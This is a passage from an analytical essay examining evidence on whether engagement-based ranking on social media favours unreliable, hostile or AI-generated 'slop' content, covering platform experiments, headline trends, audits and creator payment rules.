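Each account gets 7% more likes for its unreliable links than for its reliable ones. But when the two accounts are combined, reliable links seem to get seven times as many likes as unreliable ones, because the large account posted most of the reliable links. Comparing each user's posts only with that user's other posts removes the effect of some users having more followers or being better at writing posts.

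On all seven platforms, users got more engagement for links to lower-quality sites. Overall, links to the lowest-quality sites got roughly 7% more engagement than links to the highest-quality ones. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms can't be the whole cause. People seem to react a little more to these links wherever they see them.

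The gap appears to come more from weak engagement with well-known outlets, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, than from unusually strong engagement with unreliable sites. Paywalls don't explain this pattern, which remained after the researchers accounted for them.

An engagement ranker also compares posts from different accounts, so this result doesn't show what it would select. If a site sorted all 200 posts in the example by likes, the large account's posts would fill the first 100 places, and 90% of them would be reliable, compared with 50% of all 200. Ranking by total likes would then improve the feed, even though each account gets more likes for its unreliable links than for its reliable ones.

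X was the only platform with data on views. Users' lower-quality links also got more views there, but the relationship was a fifth as strong as the one for engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X's ranking may have limited the reach of these posts, or that the people who reshared them may have had few followers. The study leaves out Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, where ranking affects far more people than on most of the seven platforms it covers.

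### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports two experiments that randomly assigned consenting American users to a chronological feed or the usual ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

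The table gives figures from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The changes are relative to the ranked feed.

| Type of post | Average share of feed | Change in chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, untrustworthy source | 2.6% | **+68.8%** |
| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | **−43%** |
| Instagram, untrustworthy source | 1.3% | +22.1% |
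| Instagram, uncivil | 1.6% | No decrease |

If the average shares describe the ranked feed, Facebook's chronological feed had about 18 more posts from untrustworthy sources and 14 fewer uncivil posts per 1,000 than the ranked feed. If people saw 20% fewer posts, in line with the drop in time spent on Facebook, the number they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by about 35%, less than the 69% rise in those sources' share of the feed.

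The averages probably hide large differences between people. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) analysed data on all active American adults on the two platforms in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. Most saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and exposure was highly concentrated. A modest change in the average could therefore mean a big change for a small group and almost none for everyone else.

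### Why the ranked feed had fewer untrustworthy posts

These experiments seem to conflict with the finding that lower-quality links get more engagement. The most likely explanation is that Facebook's ranking also uses measures of quality, which have included fact-checkers' labels and how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook.

Suppose a pool contains 900 reliable posts and 100 unreliable ones. Predicted engagement is high for 10% of the reliable posts and 20% of the unreliable ones. One ranker shows every post with high predicted engagement. Another shows the same posts but uses quality scores to remove three-quarters of the unreliable ones. A chronological feed shows the newest 100 posts, which have the same mix as the pool.

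| Feed | Reliable posts | Unreliable posts | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Engagement only | 90 | 20 | **18%** |
| Engagement and quality scores | 90 | 5 | **5%** |

Ranking by engagement alone nearly doubles the share of unreliable content, yet the chronological feed still has about twice as large a share as the feed that uses quality scores. A comparison with a chronological feed therefore can't isolate the effect of engagement ranking on quality, just as it couldn't for time spent. The same problem affects Twitter's long-running holdout, where people with chronological feeds saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets.

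Looking only at posts that people saw in a ranked feed can mislead in the other direction. If a platform heavily penalizes unreliable posts, only those with very high predicted engagement will reach the feed. The unreliable posts that people see will then look unusually engaging, even if unreliable posts in general are no more engaging than others.

Facebook was also making unusual efforts to limit misinformation during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election. It estimates that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

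That could explain part of the experimental result but probably not all of it. If the changes had cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would have been about 3.4% without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's share, about 4.4%, would still have been 28% higher. But election day came almost halfway through the experiment, so the changes probably explain less of the result than this calculation suggests.

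The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites for factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from an account with two or more reports against it. The exact timing of most of the changes also isn't public, and a surge in false election claims could have hidden some of the changes' effect.

Later changes at Facebook also suggest that quality terms matter. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a comparison group of 21 non-news pages rose. The fall was especially steep for low-quality news sources. When Facebook stopped limiting news in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources.

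The data end on 13 February 2025, so they cover only the first weeks of that recovery, and they count reactions rather than views. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if engagement favoured unreliable news and Facebook's other ranking terms had been suppressing such news.

Platforms can reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources much further than Facebook's usual ranking did in 2020. In an experiment during that year's election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut it by about 70% in participants' feeds on both Facebook and Instagram.

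### An engagement feed built by researchers

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden quality terms by building the ranker themselves. A team led by William Brady did this on Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). The team recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

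The engagement feed showed more toxic political posts than the chronological one. Moral outrage and political content increased the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Participants didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared, so these increases are evidence that the ranking selected for this content.

The result fits the drop in uncivil posts in Facebook's chronological feed and the extra hostile posts that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's engagement feed. Instagram is the exception, perhaps because it had less political content to begin with. But political content isn't low quality in itself, especially during an election, and a hostile post can come from a reliable source. The Bluesky findings therefore support the claim that engagement ranking selects angrier posts, but not that it selects less accurate ones.

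After the election, participants whose feed limited frequent and toxic posters said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did, so they didn't seem to miss the toxic posts.

### What X shows in place of news

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. They paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Several hundred of them also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts by type of account.

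| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | **11.3%** |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | **51.6%** |

X's algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than its chronological feed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations.

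University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) quotes Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, as saying it was "shocking" to see the algorithm promote simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism. But the experiment measured who wrote the posts, not how good they were, and an activist can be more careful with facts than a news organisation that runs a sensational tabloid. Entertainment accounts also took more of the space that news organisations lost, gaining 9 posts in every 100 compared with 6 for activists.

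News organisations could lose space in a ranked feed for reasons unrelated to quality. Many post throughout the day, so their posts take up a lot of a chronological feed. A ranker that ignored how often accounts post would probably reduce their share even if it gave no advantage to other kinds of post.

News outlets may lose visibility under engagement ranking partly because they post links. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected. The Associated Press and the New York Times were among the accounts that lost the most visibility in the engagement feed. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, while those that posted more links to other websites lost it. A reader who follows a link leaves the platform, so a ranker designed to keep people there might push down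 journalism regardless of its quality. But these are correlations between accounts, and the researchers didn't test what happens when the same account stops posting links.

### How ranking changes the pool

X's algorithm also changed which accounts people chose to follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow news organisations. If they had switched back at the end, their chronological feeds would have contained about 28% more posts from conservative activists than the feeds of people who had never switched, with a margin of error from about 5% to 52%.

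Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. When people who had already been using the algorithmic feed turned it off for seven weeks, the kinds of accounts they followed didn't change significantly. The conclusion is plausible, since unfollowing takes effort, but they infer it from two different groups. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't.

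The audits of Twitter described earlier couldn't measure how much ranking had already influenced people's chronological feeds. This experiment suggests that seven weeks can be enough to change them noticeably. The 2020 Facebook experiment had a related problem. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Posts that Facebook's algorithm had shown to those friends could therefore appear in chronological feeds as reshares.

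### Selection from a fixed pool

Companies can measure the relationship between engagement and quality more directly than outside researchers can, because they can score posts before ranking them. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. Another, from 2020, found that users were more likely to call a post with very high reach "bad for the world" than an average post. The second result is harder to interpret, because a post that reaches millions of people also reaches many it wasn't meant for.

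Staff from several platforms told the same workshop that they had found negative relationships between engagement and quality. These relationships didn't appear everywhere, and were strongest for political and health content and for posts that spread through long chains of reshares.

In the 2020 election project, researchers removed reshares from some people's Facebook feeds to test their effect. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. Reshares evidently also spread a lot of reliable reporting, so removing them is a poor substitute for scoring quality directly.

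The evidence is fairly strong that ranking a fixed set of posts by engagement alone makes a feed more hostile. It probably also favours unreliable sources on politics and health, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and a platform can more than cancel it with quality scores. Much less is known about other subjects, even though political content made up only 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds in 2020. On those subjects, ranking by engagement might well favour better content, such as better recipes or clearer repair videos.

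A better test would give randomly chosen users a feed ranked without quality terms, then use several measures of quality to compare its posts with those in a chronological feed and the usual feed. Facebook has already run part of this experiment, with the group of users whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms. Facebook could learn a lot by rating the posts those users saw, and outsiders could too if it published the results.

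## Whether content quality declines over time

Rating the posts in a feed ranked without quality terms would show which existing posts engagement ranking selects. A stronger claim is that, over months or years, engagement ranking leads creators to produce lower-quality work than they would under a different ranking objective.

The claim compares content quality under two objectives, so a decline since some earlier year doesn't prove it. If newspapers lay off half their reporters because advertisers have left, their articles will probably get worse however platforms rank them. Content could also improve every year and still be worse than it would have been under a better objective.

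Average quality can fall even as the amount of good content grows. Suppose creators upload 10,000 videos a day, of which 1,000 are good, and a few years later they upload 100,000 a day, of which 2,000 are good. The share of good videos has dropped from 10% to 2%, but viewers have twice as many good videos to watch, provided the platform can find them.

### Why experiments on viewers miss supply effects

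Most feed experiments change what some users see and not others, but creators make the same posts for both groups. Suppose a platform tests a calmer ranking on 1% of its viewers. A provocative video that gets 100,000 views under engagement ranking would get half as many if everyone had the new ranking. During the test, it gets 99,000 views from the other viewers and 500 from the test group. The creator loses 0.5% of the views, too few to notice, and keeps making the same kind of video.

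Comparing two groups of users who are shown different rankings can't reveal whether years of engagement ranking have made videos worse, because both groups choose from the same videos. Running the test for longer doesn't help. Even the Bluesky trial that runs three ranking rules in nine parallel worlds has this limit, because all nine worlds draw on the same posts.

To test the claim, a platform has to change the ranking for most of the people a creator hopes to reach, for example by changing it for all users in some countries. Suppose hostile posts fall from 20% to 17% of new posts in the countries with the new ranking and rise from 20% to 22% in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, −5 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend that both groups share. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

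The platform could also launch in different countries on randomly chosen dates. If posts improved soon after each local launch, a worldwide event would be an unlikely cause. A site like Reddit could assign rankings to separate communities, which would provide thousands of units instead of a few dozen. That would work best where people write mainly for one community.

Having few markets limits what a test can detect. The rule of thumb for launch tests, n = 16σ²/δ², also applies when the units are countries. If the yearly change in hostile posts varies between countries with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with ten countries per group can reliably detect a difference of about 3.8 points, so it would detect the 5-point effect but miss a 1-point effect. English-language creators also have viewers in many countries, so changing the ranking in one country might barely affect what they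 make.

Randomly assigning creators to different rankings would provide enough units to compare. It would show how individuals adapt, as the pay-per-click experiment in Kenya did, but not whether a new objective attracts different people to the work. The two groups would also compete for the same places in feeds, so anything that helped one would hurt the other and exaggerate the difference between them.

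No published study has used any of these designs to measure how a platform's ranking objective affects the quality of what creators produce over months or years. The available evidence consists of long-term trends, before-and-after comparisons and repeated audits, none of which rules out other causes.

### Two decades of news headlines

Headlines provide the longest record. *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines*, by Rozado, summarises an analysis of 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States between 2000 and 2019. Headlines became more negative over that period, as measured by language models trained to recognise sentiment and emotion. According to Big Think, average sentiment was slightly positive in 2000, turned negative in 2010 and dropped sharply from 2013.

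Big Think also quotes the researchers' figure of a 314% fall in average sentiment, which sounds more dramatic than it is. The average started close to zero, where even a small change can be a large percentage. For example, a fall from 0.05 to −0.107 is a 314% fall.

Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, studied about 40 million headlines. These came from four large outlets, including the New York Times and the Times of India, over two decades, and from news sites in 20 countries since 2010. Headlines got longer by about a quarter of a word per year and became more negative. They also used more pronouns and more words like "why" and "what", which clickbait often uses to withhold information. On many measures they moved towards the style of Upworthy, a site famous for clickbait.

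The changes were similar at higher- and lower-quality outlets, although this comparison left out the least reliable outlets. They also appeared within individual sections of the New York Times, so a shift in coverage between sections, such as from sport to politics, can't explain them.

Worse news could make headlines more negative without any change in how editors write. *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (2023) partly controls for this by following one kind of event. It found that the score for fear in headlines rose from 0.5 in 1900–1979 to nearly 0.8 in recent years, while the emotions in the articles themselves stayed fairly constant. This suggests that editors changed how they presented accidents more than reporters changed how they described them. But the early period is so long that the comparison can't establish whether the change began when ranked feeds arrived.

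Editors who watch their traffic have a reason to choose negative headlines. In 22,743 randomised trials at Upworthy, which tested different headlines for the same stories, negative words attracted more clicks, according to an analysis described by Nieman Lab. Editors have this incentive whether readers arrive from a ranked feed, a search engine or the outlet's own home page. The trials therefore support the idea that competing for clicks makes headlines more negative, but they don't show how much ranked feeds add to the effect.

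Some of the stylistic change may be unrelated to clicks. Nickl and colleagues point out that print headlines had to be short because space was scarce, while online space is almost free. They also cite a study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for online readers made them longer, but the extra length didn't bring more clicks. They sensibly make no causal claim, since the year of publication stands in for many changes.

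Falling news revenue is harder to rule out. A newspaper that has lost its advertisers has fewer reporters and needs each story to attract more readers, so it might turn to alarming headlines even without social media. Researchers could check whether, among outlets with similar finances, those that got a larger share of their readers from Facebook changed faster.

The trend also isn't universal. *Breaking the News* (2015) found that most headlines were negative but that the amount of negative news stayed roughly constant over the period it covered. A negative headline isn't necessarily bad. "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt", which Nickl and colleagues give as an example of the traditional style, is both negative and informative.

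### What publishers did after ranking changes

Upworthy is the clearest case of clickbait losing its audience. According to Nickl and colleagues, its headlines spread widely on Facebook in 2013, when the ranking rewarded clicks. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as comments and reading time, and Upworthy became less visible and its business faltered. A change of objective can apparently harm a publisher that depends on one metric. Even after the change, though, other news outlets kept adopting features of Upworthy's style.

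Facebook's suppression of news between 2021 and 2024 allows a better test of whether publishers post less when they get less attention, because reactions fell by 78% for news organisations but not for other pages. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* found that news organisations posted about as often as before, and that their weekly numbers of posts and reactions were nearly uncorrelated (about 0.09 for outlets of each quality level).

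This is evidence against a large supply effect on the number of posts, at least for national news outlets. These outlets write articles for their own sites anyway, and sharing one on Facebook takes seconds, but someone who makes videos only for Facebook might well have quit. The researchers also rated outlets rather than articles, so they couldn't tell whether the articles got better or worse.

Other before-and-after research has the same gap. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) analysed 130,448 widely shared Facebook links from 2017 to 2022 to find out how sharing, credibility and algorithm changes affected views. Their analysis provides a lot of evidence about which links reached people but little about whether publishers changed what they wrote. The evidence on how Facebook's 2018 change affected what people wrote is mostly testimony from publishers and political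 parties.

### Audits of the most-viewed posts

Since 2021, Facebook has published quarterly lists of the posts and links that reached the most people in the United States. The Integrity Institute, a group founded by former technology workers, has checked many of them. An item fails if it comes from an anonymous account, copies someone else's work, spreads through a spammy network of pages or breaks Facebook's rules. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 60% and 80% of the top items failed at least one check in 2021 and 2022.

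Content quality appeared to decline in the first year. Seitz, writing for the Daily Dot, quotes the institute's finding of a "fairly dramatic shift" for the worse during 2021. Allen reports in *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* that 17.5% of the top content broke Facebook's rules in the second quarter of 2022. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) reported better spam detection and no rule-breaking content in the lists for the next quarter.

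The Integrity Institute's *Analyses of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Reports* disputed that quality had improved much, because about as many posts as before failed the basic checks. The technology blog Pixel Envy quotes its explanation that a drop in copied content was offset by a rise in content from spam networks. Both accounts can be true, since a post can obey every rule and still be an old joke copied by an anonymous page. The shift from copying to spam networks also suggests that some producers adapt when a platform blocks one tactic.

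These lists are too short to reveal a trend in Facebook as a whole. If the top content consists of 20 posts and 20 links, 17.5% is seven items, and one more or fewer would change the result by 2.5 percentage points. The top 20 posts accounted for about 0.03% of feed views in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The lists also rank items by how many people saw them, so an item each person sees once can outrank one that fewer people see every day, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021).

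The list could also get worse because Facebook changed how it selects posts. If it began recommending more posts from strangers, copied jokes could reach the top 20 even if nobody posted more of them.

A larger audit, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), compares spring 2025 with October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers rated 500 posts per platform in each country, sampled in proportion to their views.

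| Platform | Misinformation, spring 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | about 25% |
| YouTube | about 8.5% | about 12% |
| Facebook | broadly stable | about 15% |
| X | broadly stable | about 11% |
| Instagram | broadly stable | about 8% |

These are shares of posts about health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics, not of all posts on each platform. Researchers found the posts with keywords, half of which were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, so the shares are probably higher than in an ordinary sample of political and health posts.

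With about 2,000 posts per platform, TikTok's five-point rise is larger than sampling error would usually produce. But TikTok and YouTube, where misinformation rose, are also the two platforms that gave the team access to their data interfaces for the second wave. A change in how the team collected posts or different news in October might explain part of the increase. Two measurements six months apart also can't establish a long-term trend.

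The audit also compared how fast accounts gained followers. On most platforms, accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation grew no faster than credible ones, which is evidence against the idea that they are steadily displacing credible accounts. X was the exception, where they grew about 3.5 times as fast as credible accounts.

### AI-generated posts in feeds

Image, video and text generators have changed the supply of content faster than any ranking change could. People call their low-effort, mass-produced output *AI slop*. Measurements of how common it is vary widely, partly because they sample different things.

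Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They identified AI images by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI images, and accounts that specialise in automated production had posted over 80% of these results. Only about half of the TikTok results with AI images had a visible label. Instagram had far fewer AI posts, with 13 among its top results.

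Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* examined a feed instead of search results. In May 2026, Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos by hand. It counted 294 (59%) as slop, compared with 104 of 500 (21%) in an earlier test on YouTube Shorts.

Each test used a single account, so another account might have produced a very different result. The gap between the platforms may also be partly due to the months between the tests. And since TikTok shows new users broadly popular videos until it learns their tastes, the 59% figure is weak evidence about the feed of someone who has used the app for years. The share of slop also varied by topic. Kapwing classified 57.4% of videos on TikTok's pages for children's tags as slop, but only 1.3% of those about fashion.

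Browsing records come closer to what established users see. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, analysed roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension had viewed, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam*. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content* reports that 4.4% of the Reddit posts and replies in the data were AI-written, the lowest share of five platforms. However, people who install an AI detector are unlikely to be typical users, and the Reddit figure is low partly because the site has many short replies.

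La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little AI text on Reddit. They ran a detector on 9 million long comments from 51 communities between 2022 and 2024, and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher. The share of AI text did reach 8.5% in one community in one month. AI comments got about as many net upvotes as human ones, and occasionally more. If that is typical, a ranker that uses only engagement would not favor the human comments.

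Detectors may also miss more AI content as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which used over 150,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes, found that detectors of AI images became less effective over time. The measured amount of AI content could therefore stay flat while the actual amount rises.

In Science Feedback's October 2025 sample, AI content accounted for 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, but only 7% on Facebook and 4.4% on X, according to *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. Only 16.5% of these AI posts carried a visible label. The team did not measure AI content in the first wave, so these figures provide a baseline but cannot show a trend.

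### Cheaper production and the ranking objective

The spread of AI text outside social media suggests that lower costs are a cause in their own right. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a random sample of web pages in June 2026, a share that has grown since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. UTS cites research by the company Graphite that found the AI share of new web articles peaked in November 2024 and was 50% in early 2026. Pew's figure is much lower partly because its sample includes pages from before 2022. Search engines also rank pages, however, and may encourage some of this writing.

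But low costs alone don't make slop profitable, because it also needs views. Suppose ads pay a creator $1 per thousand views. Engagement ranking gives a throwaway video 500 views on average, while a ranking that also uses quality scores gives it 100. The video costs $20 in labor to make by hand or $0.20 with AI. The table shows the profit per video.

| | Made by hand | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
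| Engagement ranking | −$19.50 | **+$0.30** |
| Engagement and quality scores | −$19.90 | −$0.10 |

The video is worth producing only with both AI and engagement ranking. Before AI, it would not have been worth producing under any ranking, whereas now that depends on the ranking. Since removing either cause would eliminate all of the slop in this example, it makes little sense to ask what percentage is due to cheap production and what percentage to ranking.

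A profit of thirty cents per video is small, but someone who automates the process can post a thousand videos a day and needs only a few big hits. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports Kapwing's finding that 278 of 15,000 leading YouTube channels posted only AI videos. Those channels together had more than 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

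Platforms have helped some AI-generated content find an audience. Michigan Public (2024) describes a study of more than 100 Facebook pages that regularly posted AI images, many of them for spam or scams. The researchers found that Facebook was recommending some of the images, which could lead to more engagement and further recommendations. A feed can also fill with slop because there is so much of it. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* notes that only Google can say which explanation applies to Shorts.

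A large increase in cheaply made videos can also make good ones harder to find, even if the ranking objective stays the same. Suppose a platform reserves 10 million views a day for trying out new videos. If daily uploads rise from 100,000 to 500,000, the trial views for each video fall from 100 to 20. A video that 5% of viewers like will then get about one like, too few to distinguish it from a bad one.

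*After One-Click Video* (2026) simulates a year on such a platform and changes only the volume of production. At the old volume, the platform stays stable. Somewhere above three to five times that volume, it can no longer pick out good content, and users and advertising revenue then decline. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, especially the assumption that viewers' attention is the platform's only evidence of quality. A platform that also judged videos by their content or their creator's record could probably handle a higher volume.

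Human creators may also be harmed. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) cites research by Kim, Jin and Lee, who found that the loss of viewers' attention was particularly large for creators who don't use AI. If some of these creators give up, good content could become scarcer as well as harder to find.

### Demotion and payment rules

Platforms have some reason to limit slop, because audiences can tire of it, as they seemed to tire of clickbait in Facebook's two-year test. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a live platform in which engineers identified creators who posted excessive amounts of AI content and ranked them lower for new and occasional users. After six weeks, views by occasional users were up 0.21%, and sessions by young adults were up 0.22%.

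Those are sizeable gains for a ranking change. But the engineers exempted AI creators who already had high engagement, so the test shows only that people preferred a feed with less of the unpopular AI content. It also compared groups of viewers, so it couldn't show whether the demoted creators stopped posting.

Payment rules affect supply more directly. In the example, an AI video that earns nothing from ads loses $0.20 under either ranking. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) observes that the big platforms have been trying to limit slop while also funding it through payments to creators and building their own AI tools. YouTube already refused to pay for repetitive videos and broadened that rule in 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025).

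YouTube went further in 2026, closing 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them and starting to test viewer surveys to identify slop, according to Constantin's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026). Some people who make their own videos without showing their faces say the crackdown penalises them too. In July, YouTube clarified which mass-produced videos can't earn advertising money. They include low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative ones and those in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026). McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that YouTube still allows AI videos that follow its rules.

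The July rules apply to everyone in YouTube's payment programme, so there is no comparison group. If slop declines in the following months, the cause could be the rules, the channel closures, bored viewers or better AI tools that make the videos harder to recognise. YouTube could have started the rules a few months earlier in some randomly chosen countries and compared what creators uploaded there with what creators uploaded elsewhere.
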